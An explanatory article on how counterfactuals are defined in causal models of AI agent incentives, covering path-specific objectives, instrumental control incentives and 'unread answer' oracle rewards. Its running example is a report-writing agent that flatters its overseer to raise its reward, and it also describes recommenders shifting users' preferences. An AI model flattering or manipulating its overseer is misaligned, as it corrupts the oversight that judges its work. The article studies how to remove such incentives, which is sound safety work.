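# What a counterfactual holds fixed in causal models of AI agent incentives

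## Causal models, interventions and diagrams of an agent's decision

Counterfactual evaluation scores an AI agent by what would have happened under a condition that did not in fact hold. Researchers in AI safety have proposed it for situations in which an agent could raise its score by influencing the person who assigns it. Suppose an agent writes reports for a human overseer, and its designer wants to reward it as if it had never influenced the overseer's opinion. This leaves open what else differs in the imagined case. The agent may have written the same report, with the overseer not reacting to it. Or it may have written a different report, or none, in which case everything that depended on the report would also have gone differently. These readings can give different scores, and an agent trained on those scores can learn different behaviour. To choose between them, the designer has to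 specify, usually with a causal model, which variables change, which respond to the change and which keep their values.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe the kind of case that motivates such designs. A content recommendation system can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they already have. Rewarding the system for giving users the right tastes would require someone to specify those tastes, which nobody wants to do. The paper calls parts of the world like users' tastes delicate, meaning that they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. An overseer's opinion of an agent is also delicate. The paper proposes training the agent so that it has no incentive to control the delicate part at all, and stating this precisely requires some formal tools.

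### Equations and noise

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces causal models to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Wright would write the effect of a disease X on a symptom Y as y = βx + u, where u covers everything other than the disease that affects the symptom. Because the equation can also be solved for x, which makes it look as if the symptom caused the disease, Wright drew an arrow from X to Y next to it. A missing arrow in such a diagram is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence, while an arrow only allows for an influence of some size.

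A structural causal model extends this to any number of variables and any kind of function. In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over from Pearl, it has four parts:

- the variables that the model explains;
- a noise term for each of them, standing for everything outside the model that helps settle its value;
- a function for each of them, which gives its value from its direct causes and its noise term;
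- a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of one another.

The functions must not form a loop. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, and their values determine the value of every other variable. We can compute those values by starting with the variables that have no causes inside the model and following the arrows.

Pearl treats the noise terms as real factors, such as genes or income, that the modeller has decided to leave unexplained, rather than as measurement error. Which factors count as noise depends on the modeller. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a physician who has no access to a patient's DNA and so treats it as noise, while a colleague with the test results can treat it as an ordinary variable. The independence assumption is also less strict than it looks. If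 two variables share a cause that the model omits, their noise terms will be correlated, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, recommends adding the shared cause to the model as a variable.

A counterfactual keeps the noise the same as in the actual world. If a modeller leaves something in the noise that the agent's action affects, they will unintentionally hold it fixed in every counterfactual.

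### Setting a variable

The equations count as causal because each one keeps its form when another one changes. The do-operator relies on this, since the intervention do(X=x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different function instead of a constant, so it can change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing the variable to one value.

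Setting a variable to x is different from observing it at x. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented clinic, where patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctors give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover if their age is below 0.4 − Δ, for some positive Δ smaller than 0.4. Treatment 0 is therefore better. But in the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because they are all too old, while patients on treatment 1 recover at a rate of 0.5 − 1.25Δ. Under do(X=0), everyone gets treatment 0 whatever their age, and 40% recover. Under do(X=1), the rate is 0.4 − Δ. The intervention removes the doctors' habit from the model, so the comparison correctly ranks treatment 0 higher. Records of which reports pleased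 which overseers could mislead a designer in the same way if the agent had been choosing its reports to suit its readers.

The potential response Y_x is the value Y would take under do(X=x) with the noise unchanged. It describes a single case. In the clinic example, it is a yes or no for one patient of known age, and averaging it over the noise gives the rates.

### Computing what would have happened

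With potential responses one can ask about a case that has already happened. Given that this patient had disease level x and symptom level y, what would the symptom have been at another disease level? The question mixes an observation from the actual world with a change that contradicts it. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, set out the standard three-step answer, which is Pearl's:

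1. Infer the noise terms, or a probability distribution over them, from what was observed ("abduction").
2. Replace the equation of the variable in question ("action").
3. Recompute the rest with the inferred noise ("prediction").

In Wright's equation with β = 2, a patient with disease level 1 and symptom level 5 has a noise term of 3, because the disease accounts for 2 of the 5 and other causes account for the rest. If the disease level were 0 and the noise stayed the same, the symptom level would be 3. In general, changing the disease level from x to x′ changes this patient's symptom level by β(x′ − x) from its actual value. Using the average noise of zero, instead of first inferring this patient's noise, would give an incorrect prediction of 0.

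Often an observation narrows down the noise without determining it, and the answer to a counterfactual then depends on what the noise represents. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a party. Bob comes 90% of the time when Ann does, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Neither is there tonight, and the question is whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If Bob breaks the pattern only when he is angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of what she does, their absence shows that he is not angry, so he would certainly have come. If he instead misses parties Ann attends because he is ill or has a paper to finish, his absence tonight gives no evidence about either, and the probability that he would have come is 90%. Both accounts fit the same frequencies, so a counterfactual requires the equations and the noise as well as the probabilities.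 Whether any data could supply them is a separate question.

The first step can take a lot of computation because it requires an updated joint distribution over all the noise terms. *Counterfactual Probabilities* uses the twin network, a device from an earlier paper by the same two authors, and *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains how to build one. A twin network contains two copies of the whole model, one actual and one counterfactual, connected to the same noise terms. The change is made only in the counterfactual copy. The counterfactual question then becomes an ordinary question about how likely various values in the counterfactual copy are, given the values in the actual copy. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) proves that this method gives the same distribution as the three steps as long as the equations have a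 unique solution, which they always do in a model without loops.

The twin network is also useful as a picture, even to someone who computes nothing from it. When a variable's two copies have the same causes and the same noise, they must have the same value, so one can merge them into a single node. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), which studies false memories in autonomous agents, applies this rule to a model of how an agent updates its beliefs. The agent's stored memory is not downstream of the variable that changes, so its two copies merge, and only the updated belief appears twice.

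### The default rule

The merged twin network shows the formalism's default rule. The noise terms and all variables that are not downstream of the change keep their values. Downstream variables take the values that the equations now give them.

Pearl describes this as a minimal modification of the model, in the sense that only one equation changes. The resulting world can still differ greatly from the actual one, because many variables may lie downstream of the change and the rule does not keep them close to their actual values. Sjölander connects the construction with the philosopher David Lewis's term for the counterfactual scenario, "the closest possible world", and illustrates it with a standard puzzle in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If a smoker has the lesion and we set smoking to "no", they still have the lesion because it is upstream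 of smoking, even though non-smokers are on the whole less likely to have it. The model then uses the lesion, the absence of smoking and the same noise as before to determine whether they get cancer.

The rule therefore leaves the causes of whatever it changes as they were. When we ask what would have followed if the agent had written a plain report, we keep its training and instructions the same, even if only a differently trained agent would ever have written one. Someone who asks what it would have taken for the agent to write plainly is asking a different question and will picture a different world.

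Sjölander also states the consistency property, which says that setting a variable to the value it actually had changes nothing else. This provides a useful check on any counterfactual reward. If the agent did write the plain report, its score "had it written the plain report" must equal its actual score.

### Letting only part of the change through

Under the default rule, every variable downstream of an intervention responds to it. The designer of the report-writing agent instead wants the quality of the report to respond to what the agent actually did, while the overseer's opinion does not. This requires a nested counterfactual, in which a variable is set to a value that is itself a potential response.

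*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who could put a lecture online. Doing so affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose the lecture is in fact offline, and we want to know what the test results would be if it stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. Computing this takes two passes with the same noise. The first pass sets the lecture to online and records the attendance. The second returns the lecture to offline, sets attendance to the recorded value and computes the test results. These results belong to a hybrid world, in which some variables follow the actual action and others follow an alternative one. The lecturer cannot bring about that world just by choosing whether to put the lecture online, but the model still gives the test results a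 definite value.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues do the same for recommendations. The system shows posts D, the posts shape the user's opinion O, and both affect the number of clicks U. The opinion is a mediator, a variable on a causal path between the action and the reward. U with O set to O_d is the number of clicks that the posts actually shown would get from a user whose opinion had come from other posts d. Quantities of this form appear in the training objectives that Farquhar and colleagues propose and in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. A variable has this incentive if the agent can change its own utility through that variable.

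### Diagrams with a decision in them

A structural causal model has an equation for every variable, including the agent's decision, which is awkward when the aim is to work out what an optimising agent will decide. Influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed to represent decision problems, do not specify that equation. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the version in which every arrow stands for a causal relationship. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities, whose sum the agent tries to maximise, and the rest are ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision also marks information that the agent has when it decides. In the paper's example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, but the only arrow into the decision comes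 from a step counter, so the system has to use the step count as a proxy for activity.

*Agent Incentives* combines such a diagram with structural equations and noise terms for everything except the decision. A policy provides the decision's missing equation. It is a function that maps the information available at the decision, plus a noise term in case the agent randomises, to an action. With the policy added, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals all apply to it unchanged. Changing the policy changes only that equation, so one can compare policies by their average utility. Variables that are not downstream of the decision have the same distribution under every policy. The framework is still in use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which represents the problem of getting a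 model to report what it knows as a causal influence diagram.

The analysis is harder when more than one party in the diagram makes decisions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with the first such diagrams, to which later work added structural equations. Hammond and colleagues point out that an intervention in such a model can come before or after the parties choose their policies, and that the answer depends on this timing.

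Their example is a worker, as likely to be lazy as hard-working, who decides whether to go to university, and a firm whose hiring system records only whether the worker went. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. Suppose someone forces the worker to go after the firm has settled its hiring rule. The rule doesn't change, so the worker can expect 3.5 if the firm accepts graduates and −1.5 if it rejects them. If instead the firm learns in advance that a lottery will send half of all workers to university, a degree carries no information about diligence. The firm's best rule is then to hire everybody, and the worker can expect 4.25. The counterfactual holds the firm's policy fixed in the first case but recomputes it in the second. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to parties who each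 see only some of the interventions. Overseers are decision-makers too, and may read reports differently if they know their opinion will not count in the evaluation.

Randomised policies raise a similar but smaller problem. If an agent tossed a coin in the actual world, the agent's observed probabilities don't determine whether the coin would land the same way in the counterfactual one. Hammond and colleagues adopt the convention that the agent makes an independent draw for every policy and every situation it might face, so learning the outcome under one policy gives no information about what it would have been under another.

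### A plain report and a flattering one

In a small example model, an agent writes either a plain report (A = 0) or a flattering one (A = 1). Its reward is R = S + Z, where S is the task quality and Z is the overseer's opinion of the agent.

```
S = 3 − A + (noise in S)
Z = 2A + (noise in Z)
R = S + Z + (noise in R)
```

Flattery lowers quality by one point and raises opinion by two points. The causal influence diagram has a decision node A, ordinary nodes S and Z, a utility node R, and arrows from A to both S and Z and from each of those to R. No arrow goes into A, so the agent observes nothing, and a deterministic policy is one of the two reports.

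When all the noise terms are zero, the plain report has quality 3 and leaves the opinion at 0, for a reward of 3. The flattering report has quality 2 and brings the opinion to 2, for a reward of 4, so an agent that maximises reward will flatter.

Suppose we now score the agent as if it had never influenced the overseer. One way is to clamp the opinion, which means setting its value in the evaluation regardless of the agent's report. We take that value from a default action, here the plain report. The first pass sets A = 0, which gives Z_0 = 0, where Z_0 is the opinion under the plain report. The second pass keeps the quality of the report under evaluation but sets the opinion to 0. The plain report still earns 3, as consistency requires. The flattering report earns 2 + 0 = 2, so the agent does better to write plainly. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective, which counts only the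 effects of an action along permitted paths, has this form.

A designer might instead read "as if the agent had not influenced the overseer" as "as if the agent had written the plain report", and apply the default rule to everything downstream of A.

| What follows the report actually written | Reward, plain report | Reward, flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and opinion | 3 | 4 |
| Quality only; opinion clamped at its plain-report value | 3 | 2 |
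| Neither; both take their plain-report values | 3 | 3 |

On the last reading, the score is 3 whatever the agent writes, so training on it would not teach the agent which report to write. All three rows use the same equations and noise, and differ only in which variables respond to the agent's choice.

The noise has been zero so far, so the example has not shown the first of the three steps, inferring the noise from what happened. Suppose that the agent flatters and the overseer's opinion turns out to be 5. Flattery accounts for 2 of that, so the noise in Z is 3, meaning this overseer already thought well of the agent. Under the plain report the opinion would have been 3, so the opinion is clamped at 3. The flattering report then scores 2 + 3 = 5, and the plain one would have scored 3 + 3 = 6. Clamping the opinion at 0 would remove the overseer's existing goodwill as well as the agent's influence.

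The clamp exists only in the calculation. If the agent does send the flattering report, the real overseer's opinion still rises by 2.

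## What the test for a control incentive holds fixed

The flattering report scores 2 when the overseer's opinion is held at the value it takes after a plain report, and 4 when the opinion is free to respond. We can also use these two numbers to determine whether the agent has an incentive to influence the opinion, a question that comes before any redesign of the reward. The standard test compares the utility the agent actually gets with the utility it would get if the opinion had come from a different report. This test is also a counterfactual, so its result depends on what it holds fixed.

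### The definition

Carey and colleagues introduced the test in 2020 for what they called a "control incentive". Later papers call it an "instrumental control incentive". *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a post about this research, says the new name is meant to distinguish control as an instrumental goal from control as a side effect.

Take a model with one decision D and total utility U. A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision context and some alternative decision d for which

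```
E[ U with X set to X_d | context ]  ≠  E[ U | context ]
```

A context is a set of values for whatever the agent observes before deciding, and it must have positive probability. X_d is the potential response of X to decision d. The condition must hold for every optimal policy, so there is no control incentive on a variable if even one optimal policy gets none of its utility through that variable.

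The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual, so anything the decision affects by a route other than X still follows the actual decision. The agent also keeps the policy that is optimal in the actual environment, even when X changes.

The report-writing agent observes nothing, so it has only one context, and its only optimal policy is to flatter. The only alternative decision is the plain report, so the two utilities compared in the definition are the flattering report's scores of 2 and 4. These differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. Noise doesn't affect this result, because the same noise enters both utilities and they always differ by 2.

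Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe the same test as an imaginary environment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on X if the first copy affects utility. In the report example, the reward is 3 − A + 2A′, where A′ is the copy that acts only through the opinion. Changing A′ from 1 to 0 while A stays at 1 lowers the reward from 4 to 2. Statisticians who study mediation call this change the natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X.

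The definition requires a difference in utility, which can be a gain or a loss. Task quality also has an instrumental control incentive, because a flattering report with the plain report's quality of 3 would earn 5 instead of 4. It has this incentive even though flattery lowers utility by a point through this variable. Now suppose that flattery raised the opinion by only half a point. The agent would then write plainly, for a utility of 3, but the opinion would still have the incentive, because the plain report combined with the opinion that flattery produces would earn 3.5. So the incentive means that some of the decision's effect on utility runs through the variable, but not that the agent will push the variable in any particular direction.

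A related concept, intent, does better on this point because it lets the agent choose again. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) compares the two concepts, using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent. Roughly, an agent intends to influence X if, with X guaranteed to take the value it has under the optimal policy, some worse policy would do at least as well as the optimal one originally did. (The full definition picks out the smallest sets of variables for which this holds.) With the opinion guaranteed to be 2, the plain report earns 3 + 2 = 5, more than the 4 the flattering report originally earned, so an agent that flatters intends to influence the opinion. With the quality fixed at 2, the plain report earns only 2, so the agent does not intend to lower the quality, even though it has an instrumental control incentive for both variables.

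### Reading the incentive off a diagram

Applying the test requires the model's equations, which a designer often doesn't have. Everitt and colleagues prove a criterion that needs only the causal influence diagram. The diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. X may also be the utility node at the end of the path. "Admits" means that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive.

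The first half of the proof shows soundness, meaning that if a diagram has no path from the decision through X to a utility node, no model with that diagram has a control incentive on X. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X for every decision and every value of the noise, so setting X to X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, then setting X to any value does not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal.

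The criterion is also complete, meaning it rules out the incentive whenever the diagram alone could. Given a path from D through X to a utility node, we can build a model in which D is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If the decision had been 0, X would have been 0. Setting X to 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, including the utility. This model has the incentive, so no rule based only on the diagram could have excluded it. Carey proves that the same path criterion is sound and complete for intent, so the diagram does not show the difference between opinion and quality in the report example.

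In the recommender example, the criterion picks out the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. It excludes the opinions the user had beforehand, because the choice of posts cannot affect them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system with a control incentive could gain clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

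### Setting the variable at will

Value of control, an older concept from decision analysis, places no such limit on the values X can take. The agent can replace the equation for X with any function of X's existing causes and noise, and choose its policy again to suit the new function. X has positive value of control if this raises the best achievable expected utility.

Carey gives the example of a fair coin. A player who can't see the coin earns 1 for guessing which way it landed and 0 otherwise, so the best expected utility is 0.5. A player who could also set the coin would set it to heads and guess heads, for a utility of 1, so the value of control is 0.5. But the guess has no effect on the coin, so the coin has no instrumental control incentive.

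The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defined an incentive to intervene on a variable as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues object that this overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. In their example, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, so the resignation has positive value of control even in positions where no move could bring it about. Someone using this concept to predict the program's play would list an incentive that doesn't affect any move. The instrumental control incentive restricts the resignation to what it would have been under some available move. The program can therefore have this incentive if capturing the queen would make the opponent resign, but not if the opponent would play on whatever the program did.

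The diagram criterion for value of control requires a directed path from X to a utility node after we remove the arrows for observations that the diagram shows to be useless. In an example from *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after seeing a weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The weather and the forecast both have value of control; he would like the forecast to be more accurate, for example. The newspaper does not, because it can affect the grass only through his decision, and its arrival gives him no useful information about watering. Only the grass has an instrumental control incentive, since his decision can't affect the weather or the forecast.

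On a diagram, the instrumental control incentive is a stricter concept than value of control. In a particular model, however, it can be present where value of control is zero. In the copying model from the completeness proof, for example, the agent's utility depends on X, but the agent already gets X to its best value by choosing 1, so the power to set X directly would add nothing. Value of control is still useful to a designer who worries about what an agent would do with abilities it doesn't yet have.

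### Catching side effects

An optimal policy can also change a variable that contributes nothing to utility. The instrumental control incentive is defined to exclude such changes. Carey's thesis adds the impact incentive to cover them. The chapter that introduces it has the same title as the 2025 version of Carey and colleagues' paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

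We define an impact incentive using a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. X has an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between X and the value it would have had under the baseline policy with the same noise exceeds the threshold. To check this, we run the whole model under the optimal policy and again under the baseline, let everything downstream of the decision respond, and compare the two values of X. This doesn't require a nested counterfactual, and we use utility only to determine which policies are optimal.

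The diagram criterion is therefore looser. Both X and some utility node must be downstream of the decision, but X doesn't have to lie between the decision and the utility node. If X is not downstream, its value is the same under every policy. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, and the distance from the baseline to itself is zero.

Adding two variables to the report model shows how the three concepts differ. The first is the overseer's mood on arrival, M, which adds to the opinion, so that Z = 2A + M plus noise. The second is the reading time, T, which is one hour for the plain report and two hours for the flattering one, and has no effect on the reward.

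| Concept | Value given to X | What the rest of the model follows | Mood M | Opinion Z | Reading time T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of control | Any value | A newly optimised decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | Its value under another decision | The actual decision | No | Yes | No |
| Impact incentive (plain report as baseline) | Its value under the baseline policy | The baseline policy | No | Yes | Yes |

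The agent would benefit from a cheerful overseer but can't make the overseer cheerful. It takes up an extra hour of the overseer's time but gains nothing by doing so. Carey's own example of a side effect is a recommender that shows persuasive videos because users would have clicked on them anyway, and changes users' preferences in the process.

The last row of the table depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the flattering report, it coincides with the optimal policy, and the impact incentives on Z and T disappear. The instrumental control incentive doesn't depend on a baseline, because any alternative decision that makes a difference is enough to establish it.

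Reducing one of these incentives can leave the other in place or create it. Suppose a designer subtracts from the reward a penalty of λ times the distance between the opinion and its plain-report value. Flattery then earns 4 − 2λ, so the agent writes plainly once λ is above 0.5, and the opinion stays at its baseline. But the agent's utility now depends on keeping the opinion there. Carey points out that such a penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the variable it protects. The designer may want this, for example if a recommender should actively shield its users from content creators trying to radicalise them. If users should be free to change their minds for other reasons, Carey considers it more appropriate to remove the control incentive by changing the objective.

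### What a path in the diagram establishes

A diagram with no path rules out the incentive for every possible set of equations, but a path shows only that some set of equations would produce it. Suppose the overseer's opinion affected the reward only once it passed 5, and no report could raise it above 2. The diagram would still have arrows from the report to the opinion and from the opinion to the reward, but the agent would have no incentive to control the opinion. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. Statistical dependence, by comparison, is known to be present in almost all models whose diagrams allow it.

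The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, so an opinion worth a hundredth of a point gets the same result as one worth a hundred points.

The definition also covers only a single decision. Carey shows why this is a problem with a combination lock that opens at 9 and 9. Each of two decisions sets one digit, and the utility is 1 if both are right. If the first digit is 9, the second has an instrumental control incentive, since any other second digit would lower the utility from 1 to 0. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so the second has no incentive. The incentive at one decision therefore depends on the policy at the other. Carey distinguishes four versions of the concept, according to whether the incentive must be present for all or only some of the other decisions' policies, and whether those policies must be optimal. If the other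 decisions are treated as ordinary variables and no path runs from the remaining decision through X to utility, the path criterion still rules out all four versions.

*MONA* (2025) uses the criterion in this way, one action at a time. MONA is a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward plus a separate approval score, rather than for later rewards. The paper proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has control incentives on the current state and reward and on all later ones, while a MONA agent has them only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval score. Strictly, the criterion shows only that the ordinary agent's incentives are possible. But the safety argument depends on the MONA agent having no control incentives on later states, and the criterion does establish that.

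Finally, the verdict depends on which variables and arrows the modeller draws. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that agree on the distribution of all the variables under every policy but differ in whether X affects U. The same can happen in the report model. With the noise at zero, the opinion is always 2A, so a reward of S + Z and a reward of S + 2A give identical data however the agent behaves, but the opinion has an instrumental control incentive only with the first. To tell the two rewards apart, someone would have to change the opinion without changing the report, or know how the reward was built. Designers often know this because they build the reward themselves.

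Sometimes two diagrams of the same physical system are both defensible. Carey, who credits the example to Paul Christiano, describes a Q-learner, a system that learns to estimate the expected reward of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, a path runs from its action through the next state to the reward, so the next state admits an instrumental control incentive. If we draw only the part that picks the action, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is then not on a path from the action to the utility, so any influence on it counts as a side effect. Any harm the system does is the same under either diagram.

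*Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a similar problem with actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. According to the post, the single-decision criterion can be used only if no other mechanism adapts to the change being considered. The narrow drawing of the Q-learner seems to fail this condition, because if the next state stopped affecting the reward, further training would change the estimates and therefore the choice of action. The wider drawing looks safer for this system, although Carey considers the general question of which variables to treat as decisions unresolved.

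## What "the answer was never read" can mean

When a causal path leads from a system's answer through its readers to its reward, the system may have an incentive to influence the readers. Researchers working on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, proposed basing the reward on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer. Suppose an oracle forecasts a company's profit for the next quarter, and the manager reads the forecast and acts on it. The forecast can then change the profit it predicts, so a designer may want to score it against the profit the company would have made if the forecast had gone unread. But a forecast can go unread for different reasons, and the profit can differ depending on the reason.

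Without a forecast, an invented company makes 10 in a normal quarter and 4 in a crisis. One quarter in five is a crisis, and the manager then has no time to read the forecast. The manager also doesn't read it when on leave, which happens in one quarter in four, independently of crises.

The designer could condition on the forecast being unread by looking only at the quarters in which the manager did not read it. These make up 40% of all quarters and half of them are crises, so their average profit is 7. An intervention instead blocks the reading and leaves the market alone, so 20% of quarters are still crises and the average profit is 8.8. The difference of 1.8 arises because crises are more common in quarters when the manager doesn't read the forecast, not because of any effect of the forecast.

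A third interpretation, called backtracking, concerns a particular quarter. Suppose the quarter was normal and the manager read the forecast. If we intervene to stop the manager from reading it, the quarter stays normal and the profit is 10. A backtracking counterfactual instead keeps the manager's habits as they are and changes the past to explain why the forecast went unread. The profit is 4 if the explanation is a crisis, and 10 if it is that the manager was on leave.

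### Lewis's small departures from history

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives an example in which people accept both kinds of reasoning. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis considers the second argument acceptable in a context that invites it. He thinks counterfactuals are vague, and that we usually resolve the vagueness by keeping the past as it was. On this standard resolution, Jim somehow overcomes his pride and asks despite the quarrel.

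Under the standard resolution, the imagined world for a supposition about a particular time matches the actual world exactly until shortly before that time, departs from it no more than the supposition requires, and then develops according to the actual laws of nature. Without the short transition beforehand, objects would have to jump absurdly from place to place. For example, if a match was actually a foot from the striking surface at the moment we suppose someone struck it, it needs a little time to get there.

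Lewis wanted to derive this recipe from a general theory, in which a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the worlds most similar to ours where its antecedent is true. Kit Fine had raised a problem for that theory. The claim that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust seems true. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails looks much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the theory seems to imply that the claim is false.

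Lewis answers by comparing four worlds, assuming deterministic laws and a button in perfect working order. In the first, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws of the actual world, and the holocaust follows. The second world has no such "miracle", so it has to differ from ours throughout the past. In the third, another small miracle stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and the click on the tape remain. The fourth has a vast and varied miracle that removes all of these traces as well. For the counterfactual to come out true, the first world has to count as the closest, and this leads Lewis to an order of priorities:

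1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about greatly.

Under these priorities, the market in the forecast example stays as it was. A few of the manager's neurons fire differently, so the manager leaves the message unopened, and later events follow from that. The priorities also rule out a second change that would bring the profit back towards its actual value. The imagined world may therefore end up very different from the actual one, and Lewis expects small differences to grow.

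The intervention do(read = 0) resembles this small miracle, except that it breaks one equation instead of a law of nature and has no transition period. An explanation of why the manager left the message unopened might include a phone call at the wrong moment, and that call could have its own effect on profit. The intervention sets the variable without any such cause.

Lewis tried to derive the direction of counterfactual dependence, in which later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that the derivation often fails for irreversible physical processes. This problem matters less for a designer with a causal model, because the model's arrows already impose that direction. Lewis also considered imposing it directly, but objected that this would rule out exceptions such as time travel.

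### Changing the past instead

Backtracking had no general formal treatment within structural causal models until von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, supplied one. An intervention keeps the noise terms and changes an equation, whereas backtracking keeps all the equations and changes the noise. Their example has three variables, with independent noise terms of mean 0 and variance 1:

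```
X = (noise in X)
Y = X + (noise in Y)
Z = X + Y + (noise in Z)
```

In one case we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, which fixes the noise terms at 1, 1 and −1. We then ask what would have happened if Y had been 3.

| What we ask about Y = 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over all cases where Y happens to be 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Averages if we set Y to 3 in every case | 0 | 3 |
| This case, with Y set to 3 | 1 | 3 |
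| This case, backtracking to the noise in Y | 1 | 3 |
| This case, backtracking to the noise in X | 2 | 4 |
| This case, backtracking equally to both | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The last three rows all satisfy the equations, as do infinitely many other combinations. To choose among them, the modeller supplies a backtracking conditional, a probability distribution that gives the plausibility of each alternative set of noise values, given the actual set. If this distribution is normal and centred on the actual values, the expected value of X is 1 + r/(1 + r), where r is the distribution's variance for the noise in X divided by its variance for the noise in Y. As r approaches 0, the expected value approaches 1, the intervention's answer, and as r grows, it approaches 2.

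The two readings can also contradict each other. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) describes a factory where one stop signal halts two production lines. The signal is on, both lines have stopped, and the question is whether line B would have kept running if line A had. An intervention on A leaves the signal on, so B stays stopped. Backtracking turns the signal off, because only that could have kept A running, so B runs too. Liu and colleagues treat both answers as correct for different questions, the first about an outside manipulation and the second about a different history under the same mechanisms. Their method picks the alternative history that requires the smallest change to the noise, but someone still has to decide how to measure that change. In the forecasting example, it isn't obvious whether a crisis is a bigger change than a week of leave.

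De Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that observational data don't generally settle such choices. Their method lets the modeller list which noise terms may change and holds the others at their actual values. If only the manager's leave may change, the profit in the normal quarter is 10, the same as under an intervention. If only the state of the market may change, it is 4. If neither may change, nothing could have caused the forecast to go unread, so the question has no answer. Interventions don't have this last problem, because they don't need a cause for what they set.

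The idea of a cause seems compatible with more than one interpretation of "the answer was never read". *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causation in a way that works with any account of counterfactuals, including those that backtrack. The purpose of the question is a better guide to which interpretation to use. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined event, while most did not backtrack when asked about its effects. A designer who wants to remove the influence of reading is asking about effects, which favours the intervention. Backtracking could also change the answer being evaluated. If managers skip long reports, the most plausible history in which nobody read a short report may be one in which the report was long, so the score would be for a different report.

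### Unsent, unread or disbelieved

Deciding to use an intervention still leaves open which variable to intervene on. For a forecast to affect profit, someone has to send it, and the manager has to read it and then believe it. Blocking any of these steps leaves the earlier ones in place.

Suppose a company would make 6 if the forecast sat unopened in the manager's inbox. If no forecast arrives, the manager notices and pays a consultant 1 for a replacement that turns out to be useless. If the manager reads the forecast but doesn't believe it, they may mention it to a supplier, who then offers better terms worth 1.

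| Where we block the effect | What still happens | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast is not sent | The manager looks for a substitute | 5 |
| The forecast is sent but unread | The manager assumes that a forecast is available | 6 |
| The forecast is read but disbelieved | The supplier hears about it | 7 |

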